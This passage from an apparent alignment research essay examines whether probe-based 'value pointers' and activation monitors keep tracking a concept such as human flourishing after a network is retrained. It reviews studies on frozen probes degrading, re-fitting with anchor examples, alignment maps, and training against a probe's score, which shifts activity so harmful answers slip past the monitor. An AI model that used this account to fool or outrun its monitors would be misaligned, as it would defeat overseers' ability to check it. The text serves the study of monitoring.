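Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered the objection with a measurement, which they published in a fuller version in 2000. They present the same *m* inputs to networks *A* and *B* and record the activation vectors. Within each network, they compute the distance between every pair of vectors, which gives *m*(*m* − 1)/2 numbers. Then they correlate the two lists:

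*r* = corr( ‖*h*ₐ(*xᵢ*) − *h*ₐ(*xⱼ*)‖ , ‖*h*ᵦ(*xᵢ*) − *h*ᵦ(*xⱼ*)‖ ), over all pairs *i* < *j*

where *h*ₐ and *h*ᵦ are the two networks' representations. No distance runs from one network to the other, so the networks don't need matching dimensions or even the same number of units. Rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform changes of scale have no effect on *r*.

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five colours. The networks received the samples in different numerical codes, which stood for species with different sense organs. Networks that used the same code but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. Correlations across three of the codes were above 0.8, although those codes were already similar. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 hidden units had an average correlation of 0.934 when they shared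 a code. The correlation between networks with two very different codes was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Networks that learn the same task therefore often, but not always, develop similar structures.

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's results "a decisive answer" to the objection. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of dimension. Each dimension in Laakso and Cottrell's spaces is the activity level of one unit, while the objection concerned the properties a mind uses to tell concepts apart. Even a perfect match between regions of two activity spaces would not by itself show that the regions mean the same thing.

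For a retrained network, both sides are partly right. The measure makes the comparison possible and handles moved representations well. In the toy network, a quarter-turn moved the game characters to where the real people had been. It left every distance unchanged, so *r* is exactly 1, but the frozen pointer now assigns value to the wrong group.

Comparing the distances between inputs before and after retraining can miss a changed concept if the inputs are poorly chosen. Suppose the concept has changed from flourishing to looking happy. If the test set contains only weddings and prison cells, both concepts produce the same distances. The difference appears when the test set includes a nurse who is flourishing but looks unhappy and a hostage who looks happy but is not flourishing, because retraining moves the nurse towards the prisoners and the hostage towards the wedding guests. Even then,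 a few such cases may have little effect on *r*, the correlation between the old and new distances. If a concept's examples make up 1 per cent of the inputs, only about 2 per cent of the pairs include one, so *r* could stay near 1 even if the whole concept moved. A better test would use only the distances from the concept's examples to a varied set of other inputs.

Fodor and Lepore also argue that similarity is a poor substitute for sameness, because any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect can matter. A landscape with a tiger in it looks much like one without, but the difference is important. Flourishing people and people who only look happy are alike in most of what a camera records, but they differ in whether they are flourishing, which is what the engineers wanted the system to value.

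Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, brought the comparison of distances to neuroscience, so that researchers would not have to match a model's units to brain signals one by one. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues attribute some of the method's contradictory findings to researchers wrongly inferring similar mechanisms from similar distances. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairs of distances cannot capture the shape of a representational space.

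### Playing the same part in behaviour

A concept also influences a network's predictions, answers and plans, and one could call two patterns the same concept if they have the same effects. This standard requires distinguishing between information that a probe can decode from the network and information that the network uses to produce its output.

Laubrock compared six base models, with 4 to 12 billion weights, with versions that their developers had post-trained, meaning trained further to act as assistants. Probes on the models' internal activity separated human from AI texts well, with a median *d′* of 1.35 for the chat messages, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries, but the models' own answers were often close to chance or worse. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a *d′* of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, meaning it leaned towards "AI" more strongly for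 the human texts than for the AI ones. Across the six model families, post-training lowered the *d′* of the answers by 0.34 on average.

A language model computes a separate internal state for each token of its prompt. In Laubrock's experiment, the prompt contained the text, then the question about its author, then the last position, where the answer forms. Information about the text could reach the answer only through the positions that followed it. Laubrock fitted probes on each base model and applied them to its post-trained version, and vice versa. At the positions of the text, the probes lost at most 0.15 of *d′* on average at any depth. At the last position, they lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts at a *d′* of 2.66, that loss lowers the AUC from 0.97 to between 0.92 and 0.70.

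The small loss at the text positions is weaker evidence than it looks, because many probes there already had the highest *d′* the test could register. A decline could show up mainly in the chat messages, where the largest loss was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activity by its own averages and spreads before applying a probe, which removes shifts and changes of scale. A frozen value pointer would not have this correction.

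To find out which activity the answers depended on, Laubrock swapped internal states between versions of the same model from before and after supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues. In Apertus, a model with 32 layers, the base version judged the textbook summaries with a *d′* of +0.43 and the fine-tuned version with −0.04. Giving the fine-tuned version the base version's layer-16 states for the text did not help (−0.11), but giving it the base version's states for the question raised *d′* to +0.41. At that depth, the two versions differed in how they used the text when processing the question. In lower layers, the states for the text also carried part of the difference in Apertus, but not in OLMo 2, the other model tested this way.

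Fine-tuning can also correct how a model uses information. On the negated sentences, a probe fitted to the Apertus base model separated true from false perfectly, but the model's own answers were worse than chance, with a *d′* of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, the answers were perfect too. The base model had therefore represented truth but not used it correctly in its answers. In OLMo 2, however, most of the same improvement appeared first in the states of the sentence itself, so the representation had also changed.

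One of Laubrock's experiments is close to the case of the happy faces. Laubrock trained the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as written by a human or an AI. The model's answers became almost perfect on unseen news (*d′* of 4.28) but fell below chance on chat messages (−0.58), although a probe could still separate those messages about as well as before (1.32 against 1.42). Across the messages, the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe for AI-written news. Correct labels from one kind of text had taught the model to use cues that misled it on another, even though the network still contained better information that the model did not use.

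The happy-face detector meets this standard in most ordinary situations, because helping people usually makes them look happier, but it fails in the cases of the nurse and the hostage. Playing the same part is an awkward test for a value pointer, though, because attaching value to a concept is meant to change its part from something the system can think about to something it pursues. Engineers could reasonably require only that the concept contribute to predictions as it did before.

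### Referring to the same thing in the world

Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, describes Fodor's own theory as informational atomism. On this theory, lawlike relations between mind and world determine what a concept is about, and the concepts that single words express have no internal structure. According to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020), the content of a concept on such theories does not depend on what other concepts a person has, so two people can share the concept of Nebraska even though only one of them has heard of Guadalajara. This suits a network that keeps learning, because new knowledge would not by itself change what the network's concepts refer to.

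Many things can activate a detector, and the theory has to identify which of them the detector refers to. Fodor's answer, as Shea summarizes it, is that one link between the world and the concept is basic and the others exist only because of it. Flourishing people activate the retrained detector because they look happy. It doesn't respond to the nurse, who flourishes without looking happy, but it still responds to the hostage, who looks happy without flourishing. The link to flourishing therefore depends on the link to looking happy, not the other way round, so the detector now refers to looking happy. In the original network, a smile also raised the score, but only as evidence of flourishing, and the sight of the captors lowered it again.

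Engineers could test for this with pairs of videos that keep the faces the same and change the circumstances, but somebody would still have to judge whose life is going well. Shea objects that Fodor's theory doesn't explain what makes one link basic, and that in a trained network the explanation leads back to the trainers' intentions. For human flourishing, the trainers may disagree about difficult cases. Further learning might even leave the world-model with nothing that the old concept clearly refers to, which Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis.

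### Which kind of sameness a value pointer needs

The concept a value pointer picks out must refer to the same thing after retraining as it did before. The pointer has to rank plans by whether people would flourish if the system carried them out, and the most consequential plans lead to situations unlike any in the labelled videos. There, smiles and other signs may no longer indicate flourishing. Similar responses to old examples and similar distances to other concepts are useful evidence that the concept still refers to flourishing, but a detector of happy faces could produce both.

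A readout may detect the right thing in the wrong place. Byrnes's assessor scores thoughts, including plans for events that have not happened. A readout fitted to activity recorded while the network watches videos might still recognise flourishing in every video after retraining, much as Laubrock's probes still worked at the positions of the text. But when the network considers a plan, the relevant activity may be elsewhere and may have been reorganised, as it was in Laubrock's study at the position where the answers formed.

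A probe can also pick up information that the network carries but does not use to predict a plan's consequences. A plan could then raise the score by changing that information, perhaps by including vivid images of flourishing people, while the network's own prediction of how people would fare stayed the same or got worse. To prevent this, the pointer has to read the activity from which the network makes that prediction. Detection tests cannot identify that activity, so engineers would have to alter candidate activity and see whether the predictions change, though the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for steering behaviour.

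## Can the concept be found again from labelled examples kept for the purpose?

Byrnes suggested that a system might have to revisit its labelled videos from time to time so that its assessors keep up with the world-model. The most direct remedy for a moved representation is to keep a fixed set of labelled inputs, called anchor examples, and use them after each stretch of training to find the concept again and re-aim the value pointer. For human flourishing, the set might hold 100 clips of people whose lives are going well and 100 of people whose lives are not. Researchers who monitor language models do much the same when they refit a probe for a new version of a model, so there is some evidence on how well this works.

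### One round of re-location

Engineers should store the anchors as raw inputs, such as video files, because training changes how the network represents them, so saved activation vectors go out of date. After a round of training, they run every anchor through the retrained network and record the activity that the pointer will read.

They then fit a new readout to these vectors and their labels. The quickest method uses the difference between the average vectors of the positive and negative examples as the weights. Another common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights gradually until positives score high and negatives low. The best layer to read may also have changed, and a small set of examples is unreliable for finding it. When Tsatsos selected layers automatically from about 400 prompts, the choice in one model ranged from layer 27 to layer 45, depending on the prompts used.

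The new readout has its own scale, so it needs a new cutoff. Sometimes a new cutoff can mostly repair the old readout too. In the bluffing models of Bottman and Oblomkov, raising the frozen probe's cutoff from 0 to +17 would have put it between the average scores of the two kinds of puzzle in every run. On deeper puzzles, where the probe was initially only 90 per cent accurate, its AUC in the collapsed runs was 0.895 to 0.953, so resetting the cutoff would have repaired less.

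A cutoff also depends on the examples that engineers use to set it. Tsatsos set one to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the benchmark on which the probes were trained. It caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which other researchers had written, even though the network had not changed. A cutoff reset on anchor clips may therefore be wrong for other inputs.

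Before they move the value, engineers should compare the new readout with the old one. If they have kept a copy of the old network, they can run many ordinary, unlabelled inputs through both networks and rank the inputs by each network's own readout. If the representation has only moved, the two rankings will nearly agree. If video game characters have risen from the bottom of the ranking to the top, either the concept has changed or the new readout has found something else, and people need to look at those inputs before the value is moved.

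Finally, engineers replace the pointer's weights with those of the new readout. If the new scores were twice as large, flourishing would count twice as much against everything else the system values. They can prevent this by stretching and shifting the new scores until the anchors have the same average and spread as they had originally. Re-location does not undo what the system learned in the meantime. If the pointer was off target for a while, the system may have come to value steps that lead to the wrong thing, and those values stay in place after the pointer moves back.

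### How much a new readout recovers

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, ran 2,520 tests of frozen probes on two language models, with 2 and 7 billion weights. The probes detected harmful requests, private information, high-stakes situations and requests a model should refuse. Many got worse when the models changed, but refitting them on the changed models recovered most of the loss.

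Refitting does not always recover so much. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a model while reinforcement learning trained it to write code. Each prompt paired names with tasks and then asked for one name's task, which the probe had to identify from the model's activity. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at every checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. The remaining drop may mean that the network lost information, or that the information became harder for a linear readout to use. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that they can't tell a rotation from a loss of information with this comparison, and another measurement in the paper showed no clear decline in refitted probes.

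### How often to do it

Suppose that each round of training turns the concept direction by 3 degrees, always the same way. The cosine between the current direction and the original one is then 0.87 after 10 rounds, 0.5 after 20 and 0 after 30. If engineers find the concept again every 10 rounds, the pointer loses at most 13 per cent of its separation, compared with half if they wait 20 rounds.

If every turn instead goes in a new random direction, the cosines roughly multiply, and the pointer takes about 105 rounds to lose 13 per cent. The right interval between re-locations can therefore differ tenfold between two networks that move equally fast. To tell which kind they have, engineers have to compare the current direction with the one at the last re-location, because the cosine between consecutive rounds is 0.9986 in both cases.

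In practice, the rate of change varies greatly with how the model is modified. Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that it needs less computation to run, caused a large drop in 1 to 3 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning on new data caused a large drop in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, depending on the method, and left the AUC below 0.70 in about 14 per cent.

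These losses are larger than the ones Tsatsos measured, even though Duan's fine-tuning was lighter than distillation on 800,000 examples. Differences in probing may explain the gap. Duan's probes read the last token of a prompt in chat format, close to where the answer forms, and Laubrock found that old probes lose the most there. Tsatsos averaged over the last eight tokens of plain text and used the best layer, while Duan tested six fixed layers.

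Large drops are also more common for some concepts than for others. Across all of Duan's updates, the share of tests with a large drop was 57 per cent for private information, 36 per cent for harmful requests, 21 per cent for high-stakes situations and 8 per cent for requests that a model should refuse. A schedule for finding the concept again that suits one concept could therefore be far too slow for another, and nobody has measured the rate of large drops for anything like human flourishing.

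A network can change very fast early in training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fitted to a small model fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and concluded that monitoring a model during training requires planning to recalibrate the probes. A system that learns continually would have no natural pause between versions in which to find the concept again. Engineers could do so after a fixed number of steps, but it would be safer to do so whenever the anchors' scores or the direction fitted to them had changed by more than a set amount. Because the same labels can be reused, each search takes little enough computation to repeat often.

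### When the readout is also the reward

In all these studies, the probe only observed the network. A value pointer affects what the system does, and engineers may also train the system to raise the pointer's score. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), Libon and colleagues measured what happens to the representation when a model is trained on a probe's score. They trained models to be less harmful or more honest by lowering the score of a probe that detected harmfulness or dishonesty.

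For harmfulness, they used a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct that no longer refused requests and Mistral 7B Instruct, which was never trained to refuse. For dishonesty, they used the reasoning model Qwen3-14B. They fitted the harmfulness probe to layer 19 using 750 harmful and 750 benign answers from a public dataset. At each of 50 training steps, the model answered 16 prompts, the probe scored the answers, and training adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. Another term in the training objective kept the model's answers to ordinary instructions close to its original answers.

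The study compared three ways of handling the probe:

| Regime | What happens to the probe after each step | Turn from its original direction | Harmfulness of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | None | Stayed high |
| Continuously updated | Fitting resumes from the current weights | Up to about 90° | Fell substantially |
| Retrained | Fitting starts again from scratch | Up to about 90° | Fell, much as with continuous updating |

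Both kinds of refitting used the same 1,500 labelled answers every time, so they amount to locating the concept again with anchor examples after every step. The frozen probe stopped detecting harmfulness because its scores fell for harmful and benign answers alike until the harmful ones were below the cutoff. An independent grader still rated the model's answers above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The activity had shifted past the cutoff, much as it did in the toy example, but the two kinds of answer remained separable. New linear probes that Libon and colleagues fitted after training reached an AUC of 0.84 to 0.90 on the harmfulness models in all three regimes, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

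A turn of 90 degrees in 50 steps averages nearly 2 degrees a step. Some of it may come from the fitting, since two probes fitted to the same network can point in different directions when the classes are easy to separate. But the continuously updated probe started each time from its current weights, which should limit this effect, and it turned about as far as the retrained one. Some of the turning probably also comes from repeatedly finding the concept again. Training then pushes against each new readout, so the representation moves again and the next readout has to follow it.

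Ordinary learning has no such effect. A world-model's error signal depends on its predictions, and the readout's weights *w* appear nowhere in it, so any movement along *w* is accidental. When training raises the readout's score, *w* becomes part of the objective. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, split the resulting change in the network's weights into two parts. In simplified form, for a system that produces output *y* with probability *π(y)* and receives the score *s(y)*, training changes the weights in the direction of the average of

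*s(y)* ∇log *π(y)* + ∇*s(y)*

where ∇ marks the direction in weight space that increases a quantity fastest. The term with *π* makes high-scoring outputs more likely, which is what the engineers want. The term ∇*s(y)* raises the score of an output that the system would have produced anyway. Since *s* = *w · h*, the fastest way to do that is to move the activation vector *h* along *w*, and the output itself need not improve at all.

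Engineers can drop the ∇*s(y)* term by treating the score as a constant when they compute the update. Fel and colleagues found that the original probe then stayed largely reliable. When they kept the term, that probe degraded badly, although a refitted linear probe still worked. Without the term, the representation the probe reads still changes as the network's weights do. In Libon and colleagues' harmfulness setting, Fel and colleagues instead calculated the score on a frozen copy of the original network. The resulting models were less harmful than those trained with continuously updated probes, at the same level of usefulness, and harmfulness stayed easier to detect in them.

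Byrnes's world-model learns only from prediction errors, so as long as engineers keep it that way, nothing would directly push its activity towards a higher flourishing score. The pointer would still affect the world-model indirectly, because the system's values determine which situations the system seeks out, and so what data the world-model learns from.

### What 200 anchors leave open

Suppose that engineers re-locate often enough to keep up with the movement. The new readout can still be wrong, because the anchors don't determine it. A readout for a layer of 4,096 units has 4,096 weights. Adding a change *v* to the weights leaves the score of every anchor *xᵢ* as it was if

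*v · h(xᵢ)* = 0 for *i* = 1, …, 200

That is 200 equations in 4,096 unknowns, so engineers could change the readout along at least 4,096 − 200 = 3,896 independent directions, by any amount, without changing any anchor score. Any other input with activity along the direction they changed would get a different score.

A perfect fit to the anchors is therefore weak evidence that the network still has the concept of flourishing. When there are fewer points than dimensions, and the points are not specially aligned, some linear readout will fit any labels. If someone shuffled the 200 labels at random, a readout would still fit all of them, so a network that had completely lost the concept would pass the same test.

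The usual reply is that engineers' methods favour some readouts in this enormous set over others. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to make factually correct claims by rewarding it according to probes on its internal features. It argues that very simple probes limit the solutions that training can find, and that a pretrained network already contains the features that matter, so a probe needs few labels. Engineers also use regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Among the readouts that give the anchors the same scores, the one with the smallest weights has no component in any of the free directions, because such a component would make the weights larger without improving the fit.

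Regularisation determines which readout engineers get, but that readout can still be the wrong one. Suppose a network represents each clip with two numbers, one for how happy the person looks and one for how well the person's life is going. The anchors are wedding guests at (1, 1) and prisoners at (0, 0). They don't include the tired nurse who is proud of her work, at (0, 1), or the hostage smiling for his captors, at (1, 0). Every readout in the table gives the wedding guests 1 and the prisoners 0.

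| Readout | Weights | Wedding guests | Prisoners | Nurse | Hostage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life going well | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looking happy | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest weights | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest weights after retraining | (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The smallest weights that fit the anchors are equal for the two features, so the nurse and the hostage get the same score. In the last row, further training has tripled the activity for looking happy, which puts the wedding guests at (3, 1) and the hostage at (3, 0). The network still represents how well each life is going as it did before. But when engineers refit, the smallest weights now favor the stronger feature, and the hostage scores 0.9 to the nurse's 0.1. Here, finding the concept again causes the drift, and the anchor scores do not change.

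Adding a hundred more weddings would not help, because they put no new condition on the weights. Adding the nurse as a positive example forces the readout to be (0, 1), whatever the strength of the other feature. The variety of the anchors therefore matters more than their number, but someone has to think of including a case like the nurse.

### How well the reply holds up

Simple readouts do much better in practice than one might expect from the counting argument. Tsatsos fitted probes to at most 450 prompts in models with 3,584 to 5,120 units per layer, leaving at least 3,134 free directions in the smallest model and 4,670 in the largest. The probes still had AUCs of about 0.9 on unfamiliar types of prompt. They would have done far worse if the free directions had been filled at random.

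Performance fell when the new examples came from a different source. On OR-Bench, the same base-model probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84. Libon and colleagues found a larger gap for dishonesty. They trained probes on cases where a model was instructed to deceive, and the AUC was 0.99 on new cases of that kind. It was 0.73 on a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their own beliefs, even before any training against the probe. Using the instructed cases as anchors would therefore have recovered a narrower concept than dishonesty.

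Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, studied the same problem in image classifiers trained on ten tasks in sequence. They stored a share of the old images and mixed them into later training, a technique called replay. Even a small store kept the old classes separable inside the network. The output layer still misclassified many old images, because many boundaries sorted the stored images perfectly and training usually settled on one that missed the true boundary between the classes. The gap between this separability and the output layer's accuracy disappeared only when the store contained nearly all of the old data.

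The network had placed the stored images of each class close to their average, so they varied in only a few directions. Images outside the store still varied in other directions, and the boundary could tilt in those directions without misclassifying any stored image. A classifier that Lanzillotta and colleagues built from only the averages and spreads of the stored images did worse than the network's own faulty output layer.

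Networks pretrained on a large set of images lost almost none of their ability to separate the old classes, even with a very small store of examples. This supports part of the reply by Prasad and colleagues. Pretraining gives engineers good reason to expect that the concept will still be there, but much less reason to expect that they can find it with only a few examples.

### Labels that rest on surface cues

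Anchors can also mislead when their labels correlate with something easier to detect than the concept, as the false alarms from Tsatsos's probes suggested. Tsatsos also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which simple word counts detected malicious requests as well as probes did, but both failed on new kinds of data.

Refitting does not remove this problem. Libon and colleagues trained models against a continuously updated probe, and one model answered a harmful request with a harmless dessert recipe. When they fitted a fresh harmfulness probe to that model, the probe gave its highest scores in the recipe to the word "bomb". They take this as a sign that the network still represents harmfulness, but the probe could just as well be responding to the word. Their labelling method makes this more likely, because it labels every token in a harmful answer "harmful", including tokens that are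 harmless by themselves.

Carefully designed examples help. The safe and unsafe requests in XSTest share the same alarming words, and probes clearly beat a classifier that used only the text. Engineers could likewise pair clips of flourishing with other clips that show the same smiles. But they can only balance the cues they think of, and they do it once, while the network keeps learning new features. Suppose most of the flourishing clips came from people's phones and most of the others from news broadcasts. This might do no harm until the network learned to represent broadcast graphics strongly. The next refit would then rely on those graphics, as it relied on looking happy in the toy example. An anchor set that worked for the first ten re-locations could therefore fail at the eleventh.

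### Labels that age

The Libon study reused its anchors for only 50 training steps. In a system that learned for years, both the network and the world would move away from the clips, a problem the study could not show. There is little evidence on this, but it could happen in at least three ways.

The anchors may become unusual inputs. In the networks that Lanzillotta and colleagues trained without replay, the activity for an old class quickly dropped out of the directions that the network used to tell its current classes apart, and soon looked like the activity for classes the network had never seen. Clips of people from years ago could likewise end up in a part of the representation space that the system rarely uses to represent the present, and a readout fitted there might work poorly elsewhere. The effect was much weaker in pretrained networks, which a large world-model trained on broad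 data would probably resemble more. Engineers could mix the anchors into the training data to keep them familiar, but the network would then learn those 200 clips in particular, and their activity would no longer be typical of the concept, as happened with the stored images.

The network may also learn something about an anchor that the labeller did not know. Suppose the smiling couple in one clip turn out to be actors in an advertisement. The network correctly moves its representation of the clip away from those of flourishing people, but the clip is still labelled as an example of flourishing. With 200 anchors and 4,096 weights, a readout can fit this label perfectly by using one of the spare directions, so the fit would not reveal the mistake. A stronger penalty on the weights would make the readout more likely to miss the label, and that error would draw attention to the clip.

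Finally, people's judgement of the clips may change. In the 1950s, a labeller might have marked a film of a cheerful family in a smoke-filled living room as a clear example of flourishing. Engineers can replace old anchors with new ones, but they have to decide which of the old labels were mistakes. If they replace a few each year, a readout that tracks the anchors perfectly will also follow any gradual shift in the labellers' opinions, whether or not it is an improvement.

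### When the system knows more than the labellers

New labels are useful only if the labellers can tell what is happening in the examples. Suppose the system learns, before anyone else does, that a drug makes people healthy and contented for ten years and then destroys their memory. Labellers who watch clips of patients in their third year on the drug will mark them as flourishing, while the world-model represents them as people who will be badly harmed.

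A world-model with detailed knowledge of people will have a concept of flourishing and another of what a human observer would call flourishing. The two agree on the old, clear cases, so the anchors fit both equally well and cannot separate them. They disagree on the drug clips, where the labels match the observer's opinion. Each refit that includes such labels therefore moves the pointer towards the observer's opinion and improves the fit. A pointer to the observer's opinion would reward the system for plans that look good to people, and the difference between the two concepts would matter most when the system predicts consequences better than people do.

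Prasad and colleagues use probes partly to avoid this kind of dependence. They contrast their method with the common practice of training a separate model to predict what a human verifier would say. Their probes read features the network has already formed, but they still fit those probes to labelled data, so labellers' consistent mistakes can still affect the result. Their task is also easier to check than flourishing, since people can often look up whether a factual claim is true.

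Engineers could label only the cases that people can judge with confidence and rely on the readout to extend correctly to harder ones. This is risky, because Laubrock's probe for truth was trained on sentences whose truth was beyond doubt and still failed on negated ones in two models. An AI system could instead help the labellers, but the labels would then depend on that system's own idea of flourishing, which the engineers would also have to check.

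They could also wait, since clips of the patients would get better labels after ten years, once everyone could see what the drug had done. This would work for many medical and social questions, but not for plans whose harm is irreversible or never becomes visible to people. It also makes the problem of ageing worse, because the most reliable labels would belong to the oldest clips, and the network and the world would have had the most time to change since those were recorded.

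## Can the readout follow the concept without new labels?

Re-location needs labels because it searches the retrained network from scratch. Engineers who have kept a copy of the old network already have a working pointer to the concept there, so they only need to convert positions in the old network's activation space into positions in the new one's. An alignment map makes this conversion, and engineers can fit one on unlabelled inputs.

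### Fitting the map

Engineers take a large and varied set of inputs, say 10,000 random video clips, and run each clip through both networks, recording the activity at the layer the pointer reads. Each clip gives a pair of activation vectors, *h* from the old network and *h′* from the retrained one. They then look for the matrix *A* and the shift *b* that make

*h′ ≈ Ah + b*

as accurate as possible over all the pairs, usually by least squares (the smallest total squared error). This form covers the rotations, changes of scale and sideways shifts of the toy network. It also covers stretches along some directions but not others, and mixtures in which one unit's new activity combines the old activity of several.

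For a layer of 4,096 units, each row of *A* has 4,096 entries and *b* adds one more, so the fit needs at least 4,097 clips. That is far more than the 200 anchors, but these clips need only computation, not labels. They also constrain the readout much more tightly. The anchors left 3,896 directions free, while thousands of random clips leave none free as long as they vary along all of them. Some of the random clips will also show unhappy people smiling, whereas somebody had to think of including the hostage who smiles for the camera among the anchors.

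### Readouts and steering directions move differently

Suppose that *A* has an inverse and that the map is exact. The old pointer gave the score *s = w · h*, and *h* equals *A⁻¹(h′ − b)*. Substituting gives

*s = w · A⁻¹(h′ − b) = (A⁻ᵀw) · h′ − w · A⁻¹b*

where *A⁻ᵀ* is the inverse of *A* with its rows and columns swapped. The new weights are therefore *A⁻ᵀw*. The last term is the same for every input, so it only moves the cutoff. If engineers include it, the new pointer reproduces the old scores exactly, on the old scale. When further training halves all the activity, for example, *A⁻ᵀ* doubles the weights, and flourishing counts as much as before against everything else the system values.

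Engineers can also use a direction to change the network's activity, by adding a vector *v* that pushes it towards a concept. Researchers call this steering. If the old network's activity moves from *h* to *h + v*, the corresponding activity in the new network moves from *Ah + b* to *A(h + v) + b*. The shift *b* cancels, so the new steering direction is *Av*, which can be computed without inverting *A*.

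The two rules can change the same vector in different ways. Suppose the first number in the old network represents how well a person's life is going and the second represents how happy the person looks. The pointer *w* and the steering direction *v* are both (1, 0). Retraining then adds the second number to the first, so *A* has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), and *A⁻ᵀ* has the rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1). The pointer becomes *A⁻ᵀw* = (1, −1), while the steering direction *Av* is still (1, 0).

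| Scene | Old activity | New activity | Score with (1, −1) | Score with (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding guests | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Prisoners | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Tired, proud nurse | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Smiling hostage | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

If engineers moved the pointer by the steering rule, it would give the hostage the same score as the nurse. Moving the steering push by the pointer's rule also gives the wrong result. The correct push, (1, 0), moves the prisoners to where the nurse is. A push of (1, −1) moves them to a point that corresponds to (2, −1) in the old network, where their lives are going twice as well as the nurse's but they look more miserable than they did in the cell.

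If training only rotates the space, the two rules agree, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose and so *A⁻ᵀ* equals *A*. If it scales the space uniformly, the results differ only in length. They differ in direction when training stretches or mixes the space unevenly.

In practice, engineers seldom invert *A*, because inversion magnifies errors wherever the map is weak. Instead, they fit a second map in the reverse direction, *h ≈ Mh′ + c*, and use *Mᵀw* as the new weights. If the pointer is a weighted sum, refitting the readout directly on the unlabelled clips, with the old pointer's scores as the targets, gives the same weights. If the pointer is more complicated, engineers can leave it frozen and give it the translated activity *Mh′ + c*. The same map works for every pointer that reads that layer.

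### The best detector is often a poor lever

The directions for reading and for steering a concept can differ even in a network that hasn't changed. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared them for two concepts, truthfulness and positive sentiment, in Llama 3.1, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models with 8 to 12 billion weights. For each concept, they built a series of directions, starting with the difference between the average activity of positive and negative examples and correcting increasingly for the spread of examples within each class.

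To compare pushes fairly, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted each one until it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering lay closer to the plain difference than the best direction for detecting. This held in 59 of 60 combinations when they repeated the test at ten depths in each model. The best probes had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference. But for truthfulness, a direction near the best probe shifted the models towards true answers only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the plain difference did. In Gemma, the plain difference for truthfulness had an AUC of only 0.60 but still steered the model.

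The gap was less clear for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the plain difference. A direction between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better, but most of that gain disappeared when the probe and the steering used the same texts.

The toy network suggests why the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the best direction for steering it. After retraining, the first number mixes how well a life is going with how happy the person looks, so a good detector subtracts the second number to remove the effect of appearance. This works for reading, but pushing along the same direction also makes the person look sadder.

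A value pointer reads a concept from the network's activity, so it should follow the readout rule. The steering rule matters when engineers test the pointer by shifting that activity and checking whether the network's predictions change. If they shift it along the pointer's own weights and the predictions barely change, they may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the concept.

### How well carried readouts work

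In Dingeto's experiments where frozen probes fell to near chance during training, the information was still in the network. An affine map (a matrix plus a shift) fitted to about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activation vectors restored the probes to normal performance in all nine cases. Dingeto then tried simpler maps on three of the network pairs to see how flexible the map had to be. A pure rotation recovered about half of what the probes had lost. Corrections of rank 1 or 4, which can act along only one or four independent directions, recovered almost nothing. Nearly full recovery required corrections of rank 16 to 64 that did more than rotate.

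Three pairs are a small sample, and the networks were small too. But if larger networks behave the same way, correcting only for rotation would leave a pointer substantially off target. Because a rotation alone is not enough, the difference between the two transfer rules also matters in practice.

Duan tried the same repair on much larger models after fine-tuning. Of 216 combinations of monitor, model, update and layer, 105 had not deteriorated enough to need it, and a map fitted without labels repaired the other 111. Probes for private information had lost 0.13 to 0.15 of their AUC, depending on the update, and the map brought them back to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. When Duan matched old and new activity from different prompts, or used a random rotation, the probes got much worse, so the gain came from the real correspondence between the networks.

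Duan counted a monitor as repaired if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC, which is a generous rule. The rule also did not take the cutoff into account. Duan reports that no monitor needed its scores recalibrated, but this is weak evidence that the old cutoffs still worked, because recalibration cannot change an AUC.

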